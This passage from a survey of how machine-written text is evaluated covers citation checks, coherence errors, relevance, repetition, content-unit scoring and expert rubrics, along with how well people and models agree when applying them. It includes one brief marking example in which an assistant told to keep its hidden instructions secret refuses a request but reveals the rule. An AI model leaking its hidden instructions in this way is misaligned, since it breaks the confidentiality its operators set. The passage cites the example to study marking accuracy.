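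*AtomCite* (2026) describes a system that checks claims against the cited page of a longer document. Two people who saw only the claim and an image of the page judged whether the page supported the claim fully, partly or not at all. The system caught 97% to 99% of the citations that both people had faulted, and all the claims it missed had partial support. A simpler method, which used only the text extracted from the page, missed almost nothing but rejected nearly half of the properly supported claims.

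These results leave out the cases on which the two people disagreed, so they describe only clear errors. We expect people to disagree most about partial support. If a page reports that a drug helped women over 60 and the sentence citing it states that the drug helps women, only some readers will accept the citation.

A citation can also pass both checks and still mislead the reader, because the cited page may be wrong. Evaluators sometimes rate sources to guard against this. Wilde and colleagues score each cited source by its type, such as official record, scholarly work or informal post, and by whether a state controls it. They plan to deduct points for invented sources but don't yet do so, so a made-up reference to a scholarly journal could still score well.

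In the comparison of four models, better sources did not go with fewer false claims. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average source score, 81.5 out of 100, but the AI judge found at least one false claim in 41% of its answers. GPT-5.5 scored 74.3 for its sources, and the judge found a false claim in 9% of its answers. Claude's answers were somewhat longer, with an average of 17 checkable claims against 14, but this explains little of the gap, because the judge also rejected a larger share of Claude's claims, 4.3% against 0.85%. The judge tends to reject too many claims, so the true rates are probably lower for both models. Even so, ranking these two models by source quality alone would have put the less accurate one first.

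## Coherence errors, from contradictions to missing context

A summary can be faithful to its source and still be impossible to follow. In one machine-written summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, Miss Manette wants to travel to France to find her father. Soon afterwards, the summary continues, "In court, Mr. Darnay is accused of treason." The reader doesn't know who Mr. Darnay is or what has happened to Miss Manette.

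Goyal and colleagues use this passage to introduce SNaC's error types. They start from Tanya Reinhart's three 1980 conditions for a coherent text: its sentences must be connected, consistent with each other and relevant. A contradiction breaks consistency, a character who appears from nowhere breaks connection, and an abrupt change of scene can break both connection and relevance.

"Coherence" covers some flaws that almost anyone can confirm and others that readers will keep disputing. Checking whether two sentences can both be true is mostly a matter of logic, but whether they are connected well enough depends on the reader.

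### Self-contradiction

A reader can check a self-contradiction by comparing two passages of the same text, and needs a source only to find out which passage is wrong.

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) used language models to insert contradictions into old short stories. In one story, the narrator says of some girls that he "did not see them again", but a few lines later they are standing beside him. Almost any reader who notices both lines would agree that this is an error.

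The researchers also give a formal definition. Let *F* be the set of statements that are true in the story, and *φ* one of them. The statement *φ* is a continuity error if the rest of the story implies that it is false:

$$F\setminus\{\phi\}\ \Rightarrow\ \neg\phi.$$

Few contradictions are this explicit, so a second version of the definition adds the reader's background beliefs to the premises. In *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, yet reporters try to find out what his last words meant. This is a contradiction only if we add the premise that nobody hears the last words of a man who dies alone, which most people would accept.

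Contradictions are harder to verify when they depend on beliefs about how people behave. In another altered story, Sir Launcelot is at first gentle and glad of other knights' fame, but later his aloofness and pursuit of glory are partly to blame for rivalries at court. Ahuja and colleagues count this as an error, but many years seem to pass between the two descriptions, and he could have changed in that time.

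An apparent contradiction can also be deliberate. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) study contradictions in long machine-written stories and acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a surprise ending from a mistake. In one of their examples, a very shy student stands up and loudly tells the class how amazing she is. Her classmates in the story are completely surprised, so the contrast looks intended.

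### Pronouns and links between events

To check a pronoun, the checker looks for the person or thing it refers to. An example summary from Pagnoni and colleagues reports the approval of an Ebola vaccine and continues, "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely to be ready this year." The summary mentions nobody who could be "they", which anyone can confirm without the article. The article is useful for the other kind of coreference error, where the pronoun clearly refers to someone, but the wrong person. The check is less decisive when a pronoun has two possible referents and the context favours one, because some readers won't notice any ambiguity.

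A link error joins two statements incorrectly. In Pagnoni's example, the generated text states that scientists have to show successful human trials and then sequence the virus's DNA. The article gives these steps in the opposite order, so checking the text against it proves the error.

Causal claims are harder to check than claims about the order of events. Suppose an article states that a minister resigned after a critical report came out, and the summary states that the minister resigned because of the report. Readers will disagree about whether the article implies this. Without a source, a reader can judge only whether the causal link is plausible, and a false link may still be plausible.

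Early automatic checkers had particular trouble with these errors. In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) tested three checkers on the FRANK data and found that they generally did worst on coreference and link errors. One checker scores each grammatical relation within a sentence separately, so it can't detect an error that spans several relations. Part of this analysis is hard to interpret because it includes results on such errors for a collection of one-sentence summaries in which Pagnoni and colleagues had found none.

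### Missing introductions, missing events and changes of scene

The other three types concern something the reader was not told. For a new character, the checker looks back through the text for an earlier mention. Under the SNaC instructions, it is an error if a person appears without any background or any relation to the other characters, but famous people need no introduction. A few words are enough, such as "a young Frenchman" for Darnay in a human-written summary of the same novel. Readers may still differ on borderline cases, such as a character the summary describes only as a mysterious man.

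A missing reference is an event or object that the text treats as familiar when it isn't. In one SNaC example, a painter writes to Mrs. Morrison to express sympathy for "her husband's suicide", which the summary has not mentioned until then. Anyone can confirm that this is the first mention, but it is less clear whether it is a flaw, because readers learn from the phrase itself that Mr. Morrison has killed himself. Some readers will take this in and continue, while others will feel they have missed a scene.

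A missing event can be hard to tell from a contradiction. Ahuja and colleagues had a model summarise a fairy tale in which a dragon is in a year-long sleep until his brothers wake him, and he then chases a prince. The summary left out the waking. The researchers call the result a clear contradiction, but a reader could easily assume that something woke the dragon and that the summary only skipped it.

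To identify an abrupt change of scene, the checker compares the people and setting of a sentence with those of the sentences before it. A change of scene is usually obvious. But stories change scene often, and there is no shared rule for how much warning a reader needs, so a report that a change is abrupt is contested unless someone sets one.

### Agreement in SNaC

Goyal and colleagues measured agreement on four of these types. Three of the researchers acted as experts and marked ten book summaries. The team used these marks to train eleven crowd workers, who then marked 150 summaries of books and films, with three workers for each summary. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the words that annotators marked. The figures in brackets are alpha after the researchers gave overlapping marks the same boundaries.

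| Error type | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| New character without introduction | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Abrupt change of scene | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Missing reference to an event or object | 0.25 (0.39) | 0.10 (0.22) |
| Contradiction | 0.18 (0.29) | 0.13 (0.21) |

The high scores for new characters make sense because the instructions give a fairly precise rule, an unfamiliar name is easy to spot, and there is little doubt about which words to mark. The experts had also written the definitions themselves.

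The agreement scores for contradictions are much more surprising, because contradictions should be the easiest of the four types to verify. The experts agreed on them least, and the crowd workers agreed on them about as little as on missing references.

Workers agreed no better on ratings of whole summaries than on most of the separate error types. When three workers rated the coherence of 100 summaries on a five-point scale, their agreement (alpha) was only 0.19, compared with 0.48 for crowd ratings of much shorter news summaries. The workers also seem to have rated something other than coherence, since their ratings correlated more strongly with the number of language errors (−0.34) than with the number of coherence errors (−0.26), and hardly at all with the number of abrupt scene changes.

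Agreement was much higher on whether a segment of a few sentences contained any coherence error. When the researchers converted the workers' marks into this yes-or-no label, alpha rose to 0.69. As with the factual errors in FRANK, people agree more readily that there is an error than on what the error is.

### 595 pairs of sentences

The likely reason for the low scores on contradictions is that they are hard to find. A summary of 35 sentences contains

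$$\frac{35\times 34}{2}=595$$

pairs of sentences, and any pair might conflict. Nobody compares them one by one. Readers rely on their memory of what came before, so they miss a contradiction if they have forgotten the earlier detail. Once an annotator has marked the two conflicting sentences, the next reader has only one pair to compare.

A program can check every pair of sentences, but this doesn't work well either if it looks at each pair in isolation. Ahuja and colleagues tried this with a model trained to recognise contradictory sentences. It reported an error in every flawed story, but also in most of the sound ones, and it almost never identified the right sentences. Two sentences can seem to conflict until the rest of the story explains them, for example by revealing that a character was bluffing.

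People can miss many contradictions even when they are looking for them. Li and colleagues had a language model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted contradictions, and asked two professional novelists to find them. The novelists found 171, while an automated checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini found 550. Judging from the novelists' scores, about 79% of the errors they reported matched a planted one.

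This probably makes people look worse than they are. The novelists earned a dollar per story and finished within two days. If each novelist read all 200 stories and worked eight hours a day, they spent less than five minutes per story. Some of the planted errors may also not have been real contradictions.

People did better with shorter stories and more time. Ahuja and colleagues had nine undergraduates studying English judge whether each of 50 stories, typically about 730 words long, contained a continuity error. The students caught 64% of the flawed stories, and 84% of the stories they flagged were flawed. The researchers attribute most of the students' mistakes to overlooked details.

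The same project provides good evidence that people can confirm a contradiction once they see it. At least three people judged each of roughly 300 planted errors, with the conflicting lines marked and explained, and the majority accepted about 70% of them. People also judged supposed errors that four language models reported in the unaltered stories, and accepted between 4% and 23%, depending on the model. So people didn't just approve everything they were shown, though majority votes don't show how often individuals disagreed.

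A simple model can test whether missed errors are enough to explain the low agreement in SNaC. Suppose three annotators each find a share *r* of the contradictions, independently of each other, and never mark anything that isn't one. Of the contradictions that at least one of them finds, the share that two or more find is

$$\frac{3r^2-2r^3}{1-(1-r)^3}.$$

If *r* is 17%, the novelists' rate, this comes to 18%. In SNaC, at least two crowd workers agreed on 14% of the words that anyone had marked as part of a contradiction, or 23% after the researchers aligned the boundaries. Agreement could therefore be this low even if every worker would have accepted every contradiction once they noticed it.

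### Do missing references have the same explanation?

The figures for missing references are almost identical, at 11% before the researchers aligned the boundaries and 23% after. The same model would fit them just as well, so we can't tell from these numbers alone whether the workers missed the errors or disagreed about them.

Differing standards seem a more plausible explanation here than for contradictions. A worker who reads "her husband's suicide" doesn't need to search hundreds of pairs, because the wording suggests something is missing. Goyal and colleagues also noticed during training that each worker had a different sense of which events and objects needed more context. They conclude that people have fundamentally different ideas of what a reader must know.

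However, they also think many marks made by a single worker were correct. In a summary of *Far from the Madding Crowd*, Gabriel Oak's "reputation as a shepherd" makes it hard for him to find work, and Bathsheba decides to manage "the farm". Only one worker marked each phrase, but both fit the definition of a missing reference. The first is a convincing example, since nothing in the summary explains why being known as a shepherd would put employers off. The second is weaker because Bathsheba has just dismissed the bailiff, so most readers will guess that the farm is hers.

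In *BooookScore*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2023) came closer to separating the two explanations. They had GPT-4 summarise 100 recently published books, and hired four experienced proofreaders to mark every confusing span and write a question about it. One question, about a character who introduces the hero to a belief called Arrivalism, was "Who is this mysterious man?" The proofreaders made 1,193 marks. Each later reviewed marks on 25 books they had not annotated, and together they upheld 79.7%.

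More than 60% of the errors the proofreaders marked were missing details about a person, an event or a motive. Even if every mark the reviewers rejected was of this kind, the reviewers still upheld about two thirds of such marks. Much of the disagreement about missing context therefore probably also comes from readers overlooking gaps that others would recognise.

The 79.7% overstates agreement, though, because it includes partial agreement. A mark counted as upheld even if the reviewer agreed that the span was confusing but not that the missing answer mattered for following the story. Readers of a short summary are likely to dispute whether the answer matters, so the result is good evidence that a second reader can see the gap but weaker evidence that they would call it a flaw.

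Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4 mark errors. They gave the model a whole summary and one sentence from it at a time, and it either reported no confusion or wrote a question and named the type of error. The proofreaders upheld 78.2% of its marks without knowing which came from the model. GPT-4 labelled more errors as omissions than people did. The researchers didn't measure how many errors the people or the model had missed, so the similar percentages show only that their marks were about equally acceptable.

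Readers also differed on how much coherence mattered. The researchers compared two ways of summarising a book. One merged summaries of its parts and produced fewer coherence errors, while the other updated a running summary and kept more detail. In 100 comparisons, the proofreaders preferred the merged summary 54 times and the more detailed summary 44 times. Some said they would accept weaker connections in return for more of the story.

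### Contradictions in longer texts

Recent work has concentrated on contradictions, perhaps because a checker can quote both of the conflicting passages. Li and colleagues built a checker that picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs and reports each contradiction with the two quotations. They used it on stories that various models wrote from 2,000 prompts, most of which called for 8,000 to 10,000 words. It found about one contradiction per 88,000 words from GPT-5 and one per 19,000 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true rates are probably higher, since the checker missed 45% of the errors planted to test it. Newer models may contradict themselves less often.

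The two sides of a contradiction are often far apart. For contradictions about geography, the average gap was 31% of the story, or nearly 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. For sudden changes of narrative perspective, it was less than 5%. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological studies from the early 1990s which found that readers have trouble noticing contradictions, especially when the two sides are far apart in a long text.

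Contradictions are also harder to find in longer stories. Li and colleagues found that the number of contradictions grows roughly in proportion to a story's length, and *ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models made fewer errors per word in stories four times as long. But a story twice as long has about four times as many sentence pairs to compare for about twice as many contradictions. The checker may also miss more errors in long stories, so the number of errors may grow faster than these results suggest.

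Tan and colleagues tried to make contradictions easier for a model to find by shrinking the text. The model first lists the sentences that conflict with the rest of a document. A program deletes them and asks again until the model finds no more, and the model then reviews the full list. On documents of about 38 sentences, this method found the conflicting sentences better than other prompting methods did, but it was not clearly better at deciding whether a document contained a contradiction. If a deleted sentence was also one side of a second contradiction, later rounds can't find that contradiction.

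In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), a model listed as many conflicts between summaries and their sources as it could, and people removed the false ones. This uncovered real errors that earlier annotators had missed. Reviewers couldn't settle a few cases even with both passages in view. For example, they couldn't decide whether it was an error for a summary to call an accident "serious" when the source said that the injured required hospitalization.

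## Relevance, repetition and omission

A summary of a council meeting can be accurate and easy to follow, yet include three sentences on the car park and omit the vote to close a school. To judge these choices about what to include, a checker has to know what the summary is for, and the summary often doesn't show this. For example, someone who parks outside the town hall every day might want the three sentences on the car park.

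### What readers mean by "irrelevant"

Suppose someone asks how to renew a British passport.

| What the answer contains | Can a checker settle the complaint? |
|---|---|
| Instructions for a first passport, and nothing about renewal | Yes, by comparing the answer with the question |
| The right instructions, then a paragraph on the history of passports | Only that the paragraph is off the subject, not that it is a fault |
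| The right instructions, with a note about a faster service that costs more | Not without knowing what the person needs |

The answer about first passports can be checked against the question, which was about renewal, a different procedure. Anyone can confirm that the instructions work without the history paragraph, but not every reader would call including it a fault. The note about the faster service is useful to someone travelling next week but clutter to someone travelling next year.

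In a specialised subject, it may take an expert to recognise a digression. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 questions in law and finance, each with marking criteria written by professionals. One criterion deducts marks from an answer that discusses Section 355 of the US tax code when that section is irrelevant to the question. Anyone can search the answer for "355", but it takes a tax specialist to know that the section doesn't apply.

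### Ratings of relevance in SummEval

Relevance is harder to judge in a summary, because there is usually no question to compare it with. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts and five crowd workers rate 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. A relevant summary included only important information, and raters had to mark down redundancy and excess. A low relevance score could mean that a summary left out the main event, included trivia or repeated itself, so two raters who both gave a 3 may have had different complaints.

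The experts' agreement across all four qualities (alpha) was 0.41 at first. It rose to 0.71 after they rechecked scores that were more than two points apart, with the other experts' scores in view. They still disagreed most about relevance and coherence, but agreed well on consistency and fluency. Raters can check consistency against the article, but to score relevance they have to decide for themselves which of its facts matter most.

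The crowd workers agreed with each other (alpha of 0.49) slightly more than the experts did in their first round. But their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts' scores, so the two groups seem to have been judging different things.

ReaLMistake, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether language models can detect errors in other models' answers, leaves out the relevance of summaries, which it considers subjective. It was designed to include only errors that annotators could judge objectively, such as a broken instruction or a claim that the supplied text doesn't support. Leaving out relevance makes sense for a summary with no stated purpose, but excluding all irrelevance would be too strict, because an answer to the wrong question also breaks an instruction.

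People can agree about relevance when they know who a summary is for or what information counts as important. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), annotators rated meeting summaries tailored to particular readers, and alpha was 0.76 for relevance and 0.81 for completeness. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), which covers summaries of product reviews, found that agreement on relevance improved in a second round, after new guidelines told annotators which product information counted as important. As with any stipulated standard, this shows only that people can apply the guidelines, which they might not have chosen themselves.

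### Repetition

A program can count repetition exactly. Fabbri and colleagues measured the share of words, word pairs and three-word sequences that occur more than once in a summary. They compared these shares with experts' ratings of each system using Kendall's tau, which would be −1 if more repetition always went with a lower rating. For repeated word pairs, tau was −0.46 for relevance, −0.38 for coherence and −0.24 for fluency. Systems that repeated more word pairs therefore tended to get lower ratings, but not consistently, and the comparison covered fewer than 20 systems.

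Counts of repeated words measure repetition imperfectly, because they include harmless phrases like "of the" and miss repetition in different words. One summary in SummEval reports that a guard at Buckingham Palace "slipped on a manhole cover" and then that he "lost his footing and slid sideways". Both phrases describe the same fall, yet all three experts gave the summary full marks for every quality, presumably because they thought the second description added something.

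Raters can penalize even a blatant repetition under different headings. In another summary of the same story, the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency but 4.3 for relevance, although their instructions placed redundancy under relevance. The crowd workers also marked it down for factual consistency, which Fabbri and colleagues consider a mistake.

Some repetition is deliberate. A repair manual may tell the reader to switch off the power before each of five steps, and an editor who wants a shorter manual may cut four of the warnings. The writer and the editor can agree on the number of warnings and still disagree about whether four of them are a fault. The dispute is easier to settle if readers will look up a single step, since they might never see a warning that appears only on the first page.

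### Listed parts and open requests

An annotator who reports an omission claims that a point is missing and that it should have been there. Anyone can check the first claim by reading the text, but the second depends on the request.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two examples. If a user asks for a comparison of two things and a recommendation, a checker can confirm that the answer contains each part. If a user asks for an explanation of a medical treatment, Sharma and colleagues expect a good answer to include unrequested information as well, such as side effects or costs. Most readers would probably want the side effects, but fewer would insist on the costs, and the answer could also cover the alternatives, the recovery time or the history of the treatment. Because an open request doesn't specify everything the answer should cover,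 almost any answer to it will be incomplete by some reader's standard.

Sharma and colleagues tested three systems that search the web and write long reports. In an average task, 45% to 50% of the failures were either missed unstated requirements or failures to combine information from several sources. This share is high partly because unstated requirements are among the most common criteria in the collection. But most of the unstated requirements that the systems missed were ones the experts who listed them had marked as optional. The specialists who marked answers in HaluQuestQA also often found them incomplete. To interpret that finding, a reader would need to know which points the specialists expected.

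### Content units

People who choose the content of a summary tend to agree on a small part of it and differ on the rest. In *Artemis* (2020), five judges each picked up to three sentences for a short summary of a document. On average, at least three of the five agreed on only 1.3 sentences. Alpha for the judges' ratings of importance was 0.46.

The pyramid method turns this pattern into a score. Nenkova and Passonneau proposed it in 2004 in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, starting from the idea that no single best summary exists. Several people summarise the same material. An annotator splits their summaries into content units, which are single pieces of information, and groups phrases that express the same one. A unit's weight is the number of people who included it. *The Pyramid Method*, by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, points out that two summaries with different content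 can be equally good, and the weights allow for this.

Suppose four people summarise the council meeting. All four mention the vote to close the school, three mention the closing date, three mention a protest, two mention the savings and one mentions the car park. A new summary that covers the vote, the savings and the car park gets 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The highest possible total for three units is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so its score is

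$$\frac{7}{10}=0.7.$$

In this version of the score, a summary that mentions only the vote gets 4 out of 4. The score measures how well a summary uses its space, so it detects needless detail better than omission.

Atomic content units are a simpler method that needs only one human summary. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), annotators break a reference summary into short factual statements and then check which of them appear in the machine's summary. If *A* is the set of statements from the reference and *A*<sub>s</sub> is the set that the new summary contains, the score, as *PreSumm* (2025) gives it, is

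$$f(s,A)=\frac{|A_s|}{|A|}.$$

*PreSumm* attributes better agreement between annotators to this method, which makes sense because each decision is a small comparison between two texts. Annotators used it for more than 22,000 judgements of summaries by 28 systems.

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* defines a summary's salience as including "all and only important information". The formula tests only whether the summary includes all the important information, so a summary that copied the whole article would get close to full marks unless the evaluator also adjusted for length.

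The method also relies on the reference summary having the right content, which is doubtful for some of the references in use. Of the 2,500 annotated documents, 1,500 come from the collection of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles that SummEval also used. The experts in SummEval gave that collection's reference summaries an average of 3.77 for relevance, and gave 4.14 to a system that copied the first three sentences of each article. One reference summary, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends with an instruction to click for the latest Manchester United news. A checker can decide with near certainty whether a new summary contains that statement, but leaving it out would not make the summary worse.

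### Marking lists written by experts

Long answers rarely come with a reference answer for comparison, so evaluators ask experts to write a list of expected points, called a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that evaluators can apply independently and reproducibly. In the most detailed rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer names a drug's main side effect.

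PRBench has 19,356 criteria from 182 professionals, weighted from −10 for a severe error to +10 for an essential point. HealthBench, which covers 5,000 health conversations, has 48,562 criteria. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, which takes many of its criteria from published survey articles in 75 research fields rather than from one person's judgement.

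Rubrics mainly test for omissions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used criteria from HealthBench to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. Of 41,180 criteria, 28,962 described content that an answer should contain and 12,218 described content to avoid.

### Two experts, two lists

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of heat pumps, and two experts each list the points that a good answer should cover. Expert A, an engineer, lists 8 points, and Expert B, an installer, lists 10. Both lists include the same 6 points, such as the fact that a heat pump moves heat instead of generating it. Expert A's other 2 points are about the refrigerant, and Expert B's other 4 are about price, noise, insulation and government grants.

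An answer covers five of the shared points and both of Expert A's own.

| Points that count | Number of points | Covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A's list | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Expert B's list | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Only points on both lists | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Every point on either list | 12 | 7 | 58% |

The two experts could mark the answer together and agree on every number in the "covered" column, but still disagree about which points belong on the list. Merging their lists doesn't settle this, because someone has to choose how to merge them, and that choice changes the score by 25 percentage points. The pyramid method would give the shared points a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, so the answer would score 12 out of a possible 13 for seven points, or 92%.

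The choice between the lists could depend on why the user asked. For a homeowner thinking of buying a heat pump, the price and the grants matter more than the refrigerant, so 50% is the fairer mark. For someone with a physics exam, 88% is fairer. If the user gave no reason for asking, the experts can only rely on their own idea of a typical reader.

### Agreement on the list

After other checks on PRBench, an independent expert marked every criterion in each finished rubric as "agree" or "disagree". The experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This is good evidence that the criteria are reasonable, but it doesn't show that a second expert would have written the same list. Expert A might accept all four of Expert B's extra points even if A would not have thought of them or considered them necessary.

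ResearchRubrics has a similar limitation. One expert drafted each rubric, a second reviewed it with the first, and a third made the final adjustments. This should catch mistakes, but the second and third experts both started from someone else's list.

A more direct test is to have two authors write lists for the same question without seeing each other's. Two studies have done this with language models as the authors. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had the same model write three rubrics for each programming task, with the same instructions each time. The three sets of rubrics were similar in length, averaging between 10.4 and 10.5 criteria. But across 400 pieces of code, switching rubrics changed the scores about four times as much as marking again with the same one (a standard deviation of 0.081 against 0.020).

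*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) used different models as evaluators. When each evaluator wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between their scores was 0.22 for one set of answers and 0.25 for another, compared with about 0.59 when they all used identical rubrics. Experts may well produce more similar lists than models, particularly in fields with settled professional standards. Still, both results fit the heat pump example, where nearly all the disagreement comes from the choice of points.

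### Agreement on the marking

Marking is less decisive in practice than in the example. Two experts used the PRBench rubrics to mark answers to 101 questions, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.59. This isn't directly comparable with the 93.9%, which isn't corrected for chance agreement. But experts who nearly always accept a criterion sometimes disagree about whether an answer meets it, even though the rubric writers had instructions to write criteria on which most readers would agree.

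Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians to find the causes of such disagreement. The physicians had marked answers against 34 criteria that HealthBench uses for many conversations. Usually two physicians marked each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained very little of this disagreement. The wording of the criteria also explained little, since knowing which criterion applied helped to predict whether an answer would pass but hardly helped to predict whether the physicians would disagree.

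Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. This pattern is partly automatic, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured answer quality from the same physicians' votes. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but they did not change when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Physicians can apparently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, but they fill in a missing detail about the patient in different ways. An evaluator could supply that detail, though this would remove only a small part of the disagreement. Most of the disagreement was specific to single cases, and nothing the researchers measured explained it.

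People agree more often when unclear criteria have been removed first. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 checks that each test a long research report or a record of a programming session against one criterion. They left out about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as requests for the "most up-to-date" information with no date fixed. Two groups of trained people then marked every check independently and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81).

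Partial credit seems to make marking less consistent. When Sharma and colleagues compared models with human markers, agreement (F1) was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two options, "satisfied" and "not satisfied", and between 0.53 and 0.57 when "partially satisfied" was added. Any extra option would cause some of that drop, but rubrics also usually lack a rule for whether half an explanation deserves half a mark.

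### The case for rubrics and the case against

The main advantage of a rubric is that it replaces a vague dispute with several specific ones. Two readers who give an answer 88% and 50% for "completeness" may not know why they differ. By comparing their two lists, they can see that they disagree about price, noise, insulation, grants and the refrigerant, and they can discuss each point. An evaluator comparing many answers can also use the same list for all of them, so that the standard is at least consistent.

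A fixed list also makes the choice of judge less important. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model judges gave similar marks when they had a full rubric, and extra reasoning made little difference. Without the answer key, every judge drifted further from the marks it had helped to set, and more reasoning reduced the drift of one cheap model by only about a fifth. Marks still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question, because a judge can work out the answer alone, which it can't do for the points an examiner had in mind.

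One argument against rubrics is that their scores look more objective than they are. A reader may take "50%" as a measurement of the answer alone, when it also reflects Expert B's view of what buyers need. A rubric gives no credit for a good point that its author didn't think of. The score can also fail to reflect how well the points fit together, since an answer can mention all ten in an order that makes no sense.

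Rubrics may encourage padding too. An answer that mentions everything remotely connected with heat pumps would score well on both lists, although most readers would find it tiresome. Sharma and colleagues found a modest correlation between length and score for two of the three systems they tested (0.24 to 0.28). They think this is largely because longer reports contain more of the required information, but they can't rule out a bias towards length. Criteria that deduct marks for irrelevant material help to some extent, but the rubric writer has to predict that material, and there is far more of it than there is relevant material.

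These objections are weaker when the list has authority outside the evaluation. If a hospital requires every discharge letter to state the diagnosis, the medication and the date of the next appointment, a letter without the date is incomplete, even if another expert would list different items. Rubrics for open-ended requests for an explanation rarely have this backing.

### How reliably models apply a rubric

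Marking thousands of criteria by hand takes a long time (RuVerBench took about 500 hours to annotate), so evaluators usually leave it to a language model. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on this task and measured their balanced accuracy, on which guessing would score 50%.

| Marker | Research reports | Programming sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
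| Human annotators, before disagreements were resolved | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models were about as accurate as the people, and newer models may do better. The records of programming sessions were about seven times as long as the reports, which probably explains the lower scores. Most models did better on the format of a research report than on its logic. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic.

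When models marked answers wrongly, they had typically either accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion or added a requirement that the criterion didn't contain, such as a particular wording. In a simplified example from Peng and colleagues, a criterion requires a programming assistant not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The assistant refuses to show a secret key but explains that a strict rule forbids it, which reveals the rule. The marking model gave a pass because of the refusal, a mistake that anyone can see by rereading the criterion.

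Other studies have found less consistent marking. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash marked research reports with the same rubrics, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.53. Agreement was lowest, by a small margin, for criteria that the rubric labelled as nice to have, at 0.48. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), which uses medical rubrics in Chinese, GPT-5.1 judged fewer criteria to be met for every system than a model that the researchers had trained to mark like physicians. Changing the model that does the marking can therefore change every system's score even when the criteria stay the same.

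Models can also interpret the same rubric differently from one run to the next. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by converting each rubric into a checklist once, reusing it unchanged, and making the model cite evidence from the text that a program can verify. With GPT-4o as the marker, agreement with human scores for student essays was 0.71 on weighted kappa, compared with 0.49 for the best alternative. Part of this gain may come from 200 human-scored examples that the researchers used to adjust their method's scores but not those of the alternatives. For the overall quality of summaries, agreement was only 0.42.

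Sharma and colleagues found that short examples in a criterion improved agreement between models and people by one to three points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria reduced agreement by about 20 points, perhaps because the new wording changed what the criteria asked for.

Different models seldom make the same mistakes. For three of the strongest models in RuVerBench, an average of only 16% of errors overlapped on research reports and 21% on programming sessions. If unclear criteria were the cause, we would expect more overlap, so most of these errors are probably the models' own. A person could therefore catch most errors by running two models and checking only the criteria on which they disagree. If each model marked 8% of criteria wrongly and 16% of all their errors were shared, they would disagree on about 12% of criteria and both be wrong on about 2%.

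## Flaws that call for expert judgement

Lay readers may need an expert to judge whether an analysis is too shallow, an emphasis misleading or an analogy poor. They may also need one to find a plain mistake that only a specialist would notice, which, unlike these judgements, can be checked decisively.

An example of a plain mistake comes from Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, who studied AI agents that carry out research projects. One agent reported that a weather model's five-day forecasts had an average error of 37.9 metres in the height of a pressure level. Its code had divided by the number of latitudes in the data (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240) before taking a square root. This made the error too large by a factor of

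$$\sqrt{\frac{240}{121}}\approx 1.41,$$

so the correct figure is about 26.9 metres. Few readers would notice the mistake, but anyone who can follow the code will agree once they see the line.

Noticing that a dataset has been misdescribed can also take expertise. Suppose a report says that doctors wrote a set of medical test questions, but the dataset's documentation says that a language model wrote them. Someone who has used the dataset will probably notice the error, but a lay reader has no reason to doubt the claim. Once the specialist points to the documentation, the lay reader can check the claim too.

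The quality of an analogy is harder to verify. One question in HaluQuestQA is why a 1,000-megabit internet connection is guaranteed to deliver only 900. A human-written answer compares this with a letter, which weighs more than the paper inside because of the envelope. An expert called the analogy "terrible", but another network engineer might think it a good one, because data does travel with addresses and other extra information that use up some of the capacity. The two could agree on every fact about networks and still disagree about whether the analogy helps a beginner.

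An expert checking for a plain mistake only has to compare existing evidence with an existing standard. To judge an analogy, the expert also has to supply part of the standard, and another expert may not share that part.

### Whether a flaw exists and whether it matters

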